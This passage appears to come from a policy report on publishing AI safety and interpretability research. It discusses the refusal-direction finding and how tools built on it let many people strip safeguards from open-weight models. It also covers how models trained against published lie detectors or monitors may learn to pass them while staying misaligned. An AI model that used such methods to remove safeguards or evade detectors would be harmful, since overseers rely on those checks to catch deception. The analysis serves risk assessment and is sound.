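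Most of these tests depend at some point on an expert's opinion about where research will lead. No published study has measured how well experts predict the risks of publication. The closest evidence is about how well they judge which safety research proposals are best.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make that judgement as well as experienced safety researchers. The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals for answering those questions. After some filtering and additions by hand, the team had 45 questions and 135 new proposals.

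Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, first working alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. It also limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal.

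Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. Those scores matched the answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the team reversed the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

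The researchers' own results are more worrying for a lab with human reviewers. The 77% figure applies only to pairs that the team selected because someone saw a clear difference. Before the discussions, and across all levels of confidence, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A publication reviewer has to judge the difficult papers too, so the figure for a typical paper may be closer to 53% than to 77%.

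Discussion helped only in some cases. Agreement was 68% where researchers were strongly confident after talking, but 49% across all levels of confidence, no better than before. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

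Reviewers of publication risk would probably disagree for similar reasons, especially about how well a technique will carry over. But TASTE tests judgements of the quality of safety proposals, and a good proposal can lead to a result that is risky to publish. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reviewer with a finished paper and a week to read it might do better. The study still gives a lab reasons to have two people assess a paper separately before they discuss it, to record how confident each is, and to give little weight to low-confidence judgements.

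*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, more directly addresses what a paper will lead to. It tested whether AI models could tell from summaries which of two papers would gain citations faster, and leading models were quite bad at it. The team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of how much a paper speeds up progress. Still, a quick rise in citations would have suggested that other researchers were building on the induction-heads paper.

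AI models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In Sherburn's test, a model designed experiments for eight problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. A lab might therefore get more from AI models by having them run the training comparisons than by asking them whether a paper looks dangerous.

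### Why a good record is weak evidence

A lab's past publications are weak evidence of how well its reviewers judge risk, because effects on capabilities are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results account for most of the total. Hobbhahn and Chan give the original Transformer paper as an example of a result with a disproportionate effect. If a lab has published 20 papers and none has noticeably sped up AI development, its reviewers may still be poor at spotting the rare result that would.

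Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 possible papers, 99 would each bring AI progress forward by one day and one would bring it forward by 1,000 days. The average is about 11 days per paper, and the 1,000-day paper accounts for 91% of the total. A lab that publishes 20 of the 100 at random has an 80% chance of missing that paper. If it does, it will conclude that the average is about one day, which is 11 times too low. A reviewer who approved every paper without reading it would usually have the same clean record, and would be right about 99 of the 100.

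Even without such extreme differences, 20 papers are too few. If one paper in ten did serious harm, a lab would still publish 20 harmless ones in a row about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is harmful, it would need about 300 harmless papers in a row. Those papers would also have to resemble the next one. Publishing 20 deception probes without incident is very little evidence that the first real breakthrough on superposition would be safe to publish. Some of the 20 may also turn out to be harmful, because a paper's effects can take years to appear.

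Hobbhahn and Chan point out that benefits are heavy-tailed too. A breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve both understanding and efficiency. A cautious lab therefore can't rely on its record either. If it has withheld 20 results with no apparent loss, it still doesn't know what it would lose by withholding a major one.

Reviewers could get faster feedback by predicting smaller and more frequent events. For each paper, they might record the probability that another team will cite it within a year as a reason for a new architecture or training method, and later check how often they were right. A reviewer who cleared the induction-heads paper as unlikely to influence new designs would have learned of the mistake within ten months, when the H3 paper came out.

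## When could a result make models easier to misuse or harder to monitor?

A result that doesn't speed up AI development may still help people misuse a model, or weaken the tests developers use to catch models that deceive them. To judge the risk of misuse, a reviewer has to consider who outside the lab would use the result, what they could already do without it, and whether anyone could stop them.

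### Harm compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. For example, if an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on the internet, its accuracy doesn't show that it has made anyone more dangerous.

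Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the misuse risk of releasing a whole model, and a reviewer can apply the same steps to a finding or a tool. The reviewer names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. Next, the reviewer looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though their conclusions may still be right.

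The team considered two cases. In the first, attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws in software, and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, so it rated the marginal risk as low. It found a considerable marginal risk in the second case, fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made these possible for years, but open image models let people with no editing skills produce them, and the available defences were weak. Both harms were possible before open models, but their marginal risks differed, so a reviewer can't clear a result just because someone could already do the same thing with more effort.

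A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026) reported that the most advanced closed models were getting good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and that open models were less than a year behind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, and recommends setting triggers for new evaluations. It adds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

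Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release something, because it doesn't account for the benefits. It also covers only harms somebody has thought of.

### Who gains from a disclosure?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They argue that the attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. World-class experts might have found it anyway, and people who can't follow the paper gain nothing from it directly.

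Who a publication helps depends on what the lab publishes. A deep insight mainly helps skilled people who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people more, because an expert could write it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that publishing a paper without code will often lead other people to make the result easy to use.

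Defenders benefit only if they learn something new and can act on it. A fix has to exist and reach the people or systems at risk at a reasonable cost. Software companies can often distribute a fix within weeks, but many misuses of AI exploit human habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Publicity about such attacks offers limited protection, because people can't easily stop trusting voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out its wider benefits to science and the economy.

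They also reject two common arguments for publishing: that another group will soon publish the same research, and that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They want each team to ask what decision it would like the whole field to make, because otherwise ten teams might each publish a dangerous result, expecting the other nine to do so. A reviewer may still consider how likely attackers are to discover the result themselves.

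The marginal-risk approach instead compares a release with everything already available, including earlier publications. The two approaches can disagree about a paper that makes a known form of misuse somewhat easier, such as one that interpretability researchers published in 2024.

### The refusal finding

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Suppressing activity in that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

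*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that different kinds of refusal, such as refusing a harmful request and declining an unclear one, have distinct directions. Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect.

Like the Dallas finding, this finding gives outsiders no control over a closed model. But for open-weight models, it led to a cheap way to remove a safeguard with little effect on most other abilities. The researchers published the code with the paper.

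They also explained why they thought this was acceptable. People already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. The new method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing power for a 70-billion-parameter model. They accepted that this "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse, but didn't think it substantially changed the risks of releasing open-weight models. They considered the risk from the models of the time relatively low, but thought this might soon change. They also thought publishing would help build a scientific consensus that current safeguards were fragile, which could inform policy and research.

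The first and last of these reasons are in tension. If it was common knowledge that refusals were easy to remove, attackers and defenders both learned little from the paper. Defenders did learn something new, because the paper showed the same weakness in five families of models and helped explain it.

### What happened next

According to WXXI News, in May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by this general approach, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered the models whose safeguards were removed in other ways.

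10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed by any method, uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that automated the approach based on the refusal finding. Uploads averaged about 89 a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups producing such models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

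Other users converted the originals into smaller files that run on home computers, making an average of 2.4 copies of each. Hugging Face no longer hosts one prolific copier's account, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's models still exist elsewhere.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. These figures are rough because a single AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The counts also refer to uploads, so the same model may appear more than once.

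Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask. WXXI News describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. It also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. The tool's developer says AI models are simply tools, and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

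### Did the finding add much?

Some evidence supports the researchers' view that they had changed little. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that the number of new models without safeguards was already rising in April 2023, 14 months before the refusal paper. It grew from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. That study and 10a Labs identified such models differently, so their counts aren't comparable. Other teams had published related work on how models represent harm and refusal, so somebody else might well have made the same discovery soon afterwards.

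The automated tool doesn't explain all of the later growth either. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, people were making about 155 models a month without it, well above the earlier average of 89. The growth in software projects using these models started in mid-2025, before the tool came out. 10a Labs links that growth to a service that made models easier to install and run.

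But the finding made it easier for more people to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals had required suitable examples and some skill in training models. The head of an AI security company told WXXI News that removing safeguards had once been a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. This resembles fake sexual images, where Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk because a technology had made an old abuse easy for non-experts.

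The refusal paper didn't bring this about alone. In 2024 its code mainly helped people who could program and knew something about how models work. The tool that almost everyone else could use came about 17 months later. The paper made removing refusal simpler than it was with fine-tuning, the code made the paper's method easier to apply, and the tool automated the process, so each step added only a little to the one before. A reviewer who compared each release only with what already existed might have approved all three without considering their much larger combined effect. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field would have drawn attention to that effect.

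The team's claim that the paper made misuse only marginally easier is therefore plausible for the paper as it stood in June 2024, but it leaves out the later work that the paper made possible. A reviewer of a similar result should ask what would happen if someone automated the method, and whether the risk would still be acceptable with the more capable open models expected a year or two later. Nobody has measured how much extra harm the refusal paper caused, and the number of altered models is a poor measure of it because many may have had few users.

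### Could defenders act on it?

Developers could not repair models that people had already downloaded, but they could design later ones differently. Some researchers have worked on defences against attacks that use the refusal finding. *INSEP* (2026) proposes one and compares seven defences across eight models. It notes that researchers had tested each earlier defence against at most one such attack, so it was hard to know how well those defences would hold up against others.

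A different approach is to filter harmful material out of the training data. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen can't explain how, even if it never refuses a request. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the hardest safeguard to undo so far, though it says protecting open-weight models is still an unsolved problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering made a model over ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biology through fine-tuning as post-training methods did.

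Filtering works better against misuse that needs specialised knowledge than against scams, which need little more than fluent writing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that major developers have begun to release models with such protections, but that how well they work against real attackers remains uncertain. The refusal paper gave developers another reason not to rely on refusals, which may be its main value to defenders. Attackers could use the finding at once on models they already had, whereas the defences help only with models released later.

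### Training against a published detector

The deception probe imagined in the previous section would probably do little to speed up AI development, and it offers scammers little help. Publishing it could still cause harm if developers used it to train their models.

A model trained to satisfy a published lie detector may learn only how to pass it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set". Developers normally keep some examples out of a model's training and test the model on them afterwards. If those examples leak into the training data, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to keep some safety tests in reserve.

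The worry that future AI models will read published work applies here too, because a model could learn about a detector even if nobody had trained it against one. It isn't clear how much this would help a model evade a probe, which reads internal activity and not just what the model writes. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan thought both concerns were much less important than the risk of advancing capabilities.

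MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses an example to show why the timing of a test matters. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

The test works well if the developer saves it until training is over and discards every model that fails. Out of 100 models, for example, 10 might be aligned, and 9 of those might pass, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned models. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because training will mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass.

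In this example, training against the test makes the model no better or worse than it would have been without a test, but the model now passes. The developer, its customers and any outside auditor who relies on the same test may then trust a model they shouldn't. The lab that invented the test could have made this mistake without publishing anything, but publishing the test makes it possible for every other developer to make the same mistake.

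One reader of MacDermott's post doubted that training ideas succeed or fail independently. If alignment is very hard, nearly all of them will fail, and trying more won't help. The argument therefore matters only when some ideas work and others don't. MacDermott also concedes that aligned models may be rarer and tests weaker than in the example. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that ordinary training already rewards many things that overlap with alignment. It argues that it is better to keep some measures in reserve and use others in training.

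*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the debate, describes some experiments in which models trained against detectors became more honest and others in which they became harder to monitor. Developers may be slow to try the technique on their largest models. Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defended research on it but called it "a massive pain" to use in current training systems for leading models. Bronson Schoen replied that if such a technique proved useful, labs would probably adopt it unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide misbehaviour.

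### How much a reserved detector helps

Repeated testing can let a bad model through even if nobody trains against the detector. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad models, and developers run it on 20 bad models whose chances of passing are independent. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Suppose someone has kept a second detector in reserve, which also misses 5% of bad models and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would catch 95% of the bad models that passed the published detector. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes both detectors falls to about 5%.

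That result depends on the two detectors having different blind spots. If bad models that fool one are also likely to fool the other, the reserved detector helps much less:

| Of the bad models that pass the published detector, share that also pass the reserved one | Chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 64% |

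Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar effect with Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. When its developers used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could be trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

### The case against secret detectors

The main argument for publishing a detector is that outsiders can find its faults, such as kinds of deception that its designers' examples didn't cover. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) shows how outsiders can test for such gaps. It evaluates probes trained on simple factual statements, using ten datasets from earlier published work that cover several kinds of deception. Differences in the subject and structure of the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance, so a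 lab might gain very little by adding more varied facts to its probe's training data. The paper favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether a reserved detector is independent. Researchers have to run both detectors on the same deceptive models to see whether they fail on the same cases. A lab can do this privately, but if its staff built both detectors from similar examples, they may have built the same mistaken assumptions about deception into their tests.

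A lab with several good detectors can publish some and keep back one that works differently. The choice is harder if the lab has only one, because other developers may train against a published detector. But if the lab keeps the detector secret and uses it as a final check, it may have faults that outsiders would have found.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Nanda's view that if developers train a model against one fixed probe, they can probably train a new probe afterwards that still works. If so, a lab could reduce the risk of publishing by releasing its method and an example probe for outsiders to test, then training a fresh probe for its own final check. Nanda is more worried about developers repeatedly retraining the probe while they train the model against it, because the model might end up with internal activity that no such probe could easily read.

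## What can a lab share short of full publication?

A lab that doesn't want to publish a result in full can publish part of it, publish it later or show it to fewer people. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) sort release options by content, timing and audience. They were writing about AI that produces fake video, audio and text, but most of their options also suit interpretability.

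Few researchers release everything. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that teams rarely publish a system that outsiders can run, often leave out the data or code needed for an easy replication, and promote some papers much more than others. Teams often do this for practical or commercial reasons. Labs therefore already know how to make a partial release when a reviewer asks for one on safety grounds.

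### What to leave out

A lab can share anything from a complete working system, through source code, training data and trained models, down to a paper with more or less detail. Ready-made software helps even people with a weak motive, such as those who cause trouble for fun. Even a bare idea can help someone who hadn't realised a technology would serve their purpose. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard.

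A common compromise is to publish a paper without its code. Face2Face described a way to change a person's expressions on video in real time, but its researchers kept the code private. Three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use much less likely, partly because engineers who could build such a product were in high demand. The shortage of engineers is less of an obstacle now that coding agents can carry out experiments, as one did in Sherburn's test.

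Redaction, or cutting passages from a paper, works when the danger is in a detail. The team with the imagined deception probe could describe its method and results but leave out the example lies, so that other developers couldn't train a model against them. Redaction does little for the imagined paper on superposition, because its main idea is the dangerous part. If the team cuts the idea and announces only that it has solved the problem, it still tells other groups that a solution exists.

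A reviewer also has to consider other research, since two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the team has already described its examples of lies in an earlier paper, cutting them from this one achieves nothing.

### When to release

A lab can set a release date, reconsider at regular intervals, wait for a particular event, or release successively stronger versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

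Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time. If developers had learned of the refusal finding six months before publication, for example, they might have had time to prepare better safeguards for their next models. A lab with a new lie detector could use a delay to finish testing its current models before other developers start training against the detector.

If others will probably find a result soon, the lab can hold its paper until another group publishes the same idea, when secrecy no longer gains much. But if the other group is a company that keeps its discovery to itself, that publication never comes. The lab can avoid this problem by reconsidering its decision regularly. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of a new assessment every two months.

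A lab can also launch a hosted tool before releasing the weights behind it. In December 2024, Goodfire launched a service called Ember, and 18 days later it released the weights of the SAEs behind the service, as promised. Goodfire didn't describe the gap as a safety measure, but a lab could use a longer gap to see how people use a tool while it can still switch the tool off.

### Who gets to see it

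The narrowest option is to send a draft to researchers the team knows and trusts. A post on a forum for alignment researchers reaches more people. A preprint reaches still more, because anyone searching the field will find it, and a conference paper also reaches people who weren't looking for it.

Only private circulation restricts who can read the result. The public options differ mainly in who is likely to notice it. A busy capabilities researcher may miss a forum post, but anyone who searches for the topic will find it, and AI developers may collect it as training data.

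Publicity widens the audience further. Anthropic released a blog post and a short video for the general public alongside its two papers on Claude's reasoning. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic recalled a meeting where everyone raised a hand when asked who had joined the interpretability team partly because one of its papers had impressed them. The interviewer asked whether such papers might teach future models that researchers are watching their internals. Ameisen described a trade-off between that risk and drawing more people into the field, and said Anthropic had so far leaned towards publishing.

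A lab can share a result more widely than private circulation, but short of publication, by giving it to anyone who asks and passes a check. These checks may be poor, as Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote in 2019 that researchers often vetted people by searching for them on Google. They suggested that organisations could instead pass an audit and then receive everything at a given safety level. Apollo Research and Conjecture, two AI safety organisations, sort their own results into disclosure levels. The main objection to restricted sharing is that it concentrates power, because a few rich labs would know things that nobody else could examine.

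### Goodfire's filtered SAEs

Goodfire combined several of these options. In September 2024 it opened a chat interface that let people steer Meta's Llama 3 8B with an SAE. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had first filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" and added filters for user inputs and model outputs.

It also filtered its next SAEs, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that they removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model.

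These figures include dead features, which are SAE units that never or almost never become active and so represent nothing useful. McGrath and colleagues don't say how many there were. If 25% of the smaller 8B model's features were dead, for instance, Goodfire removed only 5% for being harmful, rather than nearly a third. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages which model had more harmful features.

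Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. McGrath and colleagues trace these features to parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Goodfire had trained the SAEs on Llama's activity while it processed that collection.

Goodfire has said little about how it chose which features to remove. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three categories (harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours) but gives no procedure for deciding whether a feature belongs in one. This matters because feature labels can be wrong, and a company that filtered by label could miss a harmful feature with a harmless-sounding label. For the September release, Claude labelled each feature by looking for what the texts that activated it had in common. Goodfire noted that this often failed for the most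 influential features, many of which respond to punctuation or special tokens.

McGrath and colleagues didn't think open SAEs for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models didn't seem capable enough. They planned safety tests for work on larger models. They also thought some research would benefit from the unfiltered SAEs, and invited safety researchers to request them by email.

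### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released far more a year later. Its announcement of 19 December 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*, describes tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make them, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The tools include SAEs, which reconstruct the model's activity, and transcoders, which imitate a step of its computation. Anyone can download them under a licence that permits reuse with attribution, or try them on Neuronpedia.

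The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), contains no assessment of misuse risk and doesn't mention removing any features. The team took some of its training prompts for the chat models from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection that Goodfire's graphic features came from. The paper's suggested uses include fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and finding new ones. The announcement highlights a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails as a way to see how a model recognises fraud.

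| | Goodfire | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Coverage | One layer of each model | Every layer |
| Features removed | About 30% (8B) and 3.5% (70B), including dead ones | None mentioned |
| Published risk reasoning | The models seem too weak for the tools to add much risk | None |
| Who can get the full set | Safety researchers, on request | Everyone |

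Google DeepMind may still have reviewed the release. Ovadya and Whittlestone quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it. The technical paper's credits also list an early-access stage, but not who took part or why. The company may have thought the risk too small to discuss, which would be reasonable because the tools were for models that were already public. Goodfire gave its reasoning in only a few sentences, but outsiders can dispute it or check whether it still holds for newer models.

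### What filtering achieves when anyone can download the model

Removing a feature from an SAE doesn't remove the concept from the model. An SAE converts the model's activity, x, into a list of feature strengths, h, and then uses a decoder, f, to rebuild the activity from that list. The rebuilt version is imperfect, so there is an error, ε:

x = f(h) + ε

To steer the model, a user changes h to a new list, h′, and the software gives the model f(h′) + ε. The error, ε, is left unchanged, and it contains whatever the SAE fails to capture. If Goodfire deletes a feature for money laundering, the activity that feature represented becomes part of the error. The deletion leaves the model's knowledge of money laundering intact and removes only the user's labelled control for it.

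Other people can also supply the missing control. Researchers at Fudan University had released *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, more than two months before Goodfire released its weights. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a public set for the chat version. Goodfire's filter for the 8B model therefore did little to reduce marginal risk.

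*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) shows how outsiders can extend a released SAE. Its researchers adapted one from Llama Scope using text from 51 public sources, including harmful requests and jailbreaks. On one dataset, the number of features they classed as safety-relevant rose from 54,390 to 58,729. Most of the new ones described harmful topics, such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes.

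Someone who only wants to remove a model's safeguards doesn't need an SAE, because the refusal method works without one and takes little compute.

The filter was probably more effective on Goodfire's hosted service, where the company also screened prompts and answers and some users would have lacked the skill to run a model themselves. Goodfire had retired its demo interface and API by February 2026, but it couldn't have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded. Filtering may also matter more for large models, which fewer outsiders can afford to study. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) says that the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs limits research outside industry, though a single SAE for one layer costs much less.

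Licence terms are an even weaker barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

### What filtering costs safety researchers

Safety researchers often need the features that a filter removes. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) used a small language model to pick out safety-related SAE features by their labels, including features for violence, deception, illegal activities and refusal, and then used such features to guide safety training. In the paper's examples, the trained model consistently refused harmful instructions that the original had often followed. The team that adapted Llama Scope wanted its features to help choose examples for safety training.

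Goodfire's work shows how hard it is to separate good features from bad ones. One use of Ember was to detect a jailbreak and then strengthen the model's refusal feature. A user who weakened that feature might make the model refuse less, as with the refusal direction. Goodfire removed descriptions of crimes but kept the refusal control, which would probably be more useful to someone trying to misuse the model. Removing that control would also have removed a defence against jailbreaks.

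A filtered SAE can also mislead researchers. Suppose a researcher looks for a fraud feature in the 70B SAE and finds none. The model might have no such feature, the SAE might have missed it, or Goodfire might have removed it. A lab could reduce this confusion by publishing a list of the topics it removed, without the features themselves.

Researchers who ask for the full version depend on Goodfire's judgement. McGrath writes that the company evaluates requests carefully, but doesn't give the criteria. Anyone who wants to check a result based on the removed features must also get permission.

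### Studying a model without receiving it

Goodfire's restrictions were easy to bypass because people could download Llama. A lab that keeps its model private can enforce much stricter restrictions, but then outsiders normally can't study the model's internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside.

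Structured access can give outsiders more than this while the lab keeps the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, take the term from Toby Shevlane. He defined it as a controlled interaction in which technical, and often bureaucratic, measures prevent the user from using a system harmfully or copying it to escape the controls. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers, 25 of them about interpretability. Of those 25, fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models and two studied both. None relied only on a company's ordinary online interface.

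*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a system that shows how deeper access can work. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, specifying which parts of the model to read or change. The software converts the experiment into instructions and sends them to a server that holds the model. The server runs the model, carries out the instructions between the model's steps, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value while the model processes "The truth is the" changes its output from "truth" to "lie".

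This service hosts open-weight models to save researchers the expense of running them. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory on graphics chips. A lab could use the same design for a secret model, but it would have to limit what people could save. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who can see a model's internal activity and gradients (the adjustments that training would make) may be able to work out some of its parameters.

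Researchers don't always need to see a model's raw internal activity. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can train a probe without viewing the activity it learns from, or switch off part of a model without knowing what that part was doing. A lab's server could return only the probe's accuracy or the model's new answer. This would be enough to test a specific hypothesis, but not to browse the raw activity for something unexpected.

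Sometimes the outside evaluator also has information to protect. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that ran only code both sides had approved. The institute couldn't see the model's weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. The evaluation took under two hours. It was only a rehearsal, because the model was GPT-2 and the questions were already public. It also tested only the model's answers, not its internals.

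A similar arrangement could help with lie detectors that a lab wants to keep in reserve. Inside the enclave, an outside body could train a probe on a company's model, using examples of deception that the company never sees, and learn whether the probe flagged deception. Anthropic could read the evaluation code in the trial, so anything secret would have to be in the examples rather than the code.

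Outsiders could also work at the company's offices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this the preferred format but says it isn't currently feasible, and proposes technical and legal safeguards for remote work.

Access to the weights isn't always enough either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that studying how training data shapes a model often requires the data itself or copies of the model saved during training. A lab could share some of these through structured access too.

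Companies may be slow to offer any of this. Even Bucknall and Trager, who urged them to build special interfaces for researchers, left inspection of model internals out of their core recommendations, though they thought it might become important once interpretability methods were reliable. Outsiders can already use Anthropic's tracing software on open models, which lets them check the method but not what Anthropic found in Claude. With structured access, they could replace Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California and see whether it answers "Sacramento".

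## What can labs learn from reviews in biology, cryptography and computer security?

Other fields have tried the same kinds of partial release, sometimes with far more at stake. Biologists have considered cutting the methods from papers on deadly viruses, cryptographers have sent drafts to an intelligence agency, and security researchers regularly keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. An AI lab can copy some of these practices, but they depend on conditions that interpretability research often doesn't meet.

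### A list of dangerous experiments

In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences. The term means research whose results someone could directly misapply to create a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy covers only misuse that people can reasonably anticipate based on current understanding, so researchers don't have to foresee every possible use.

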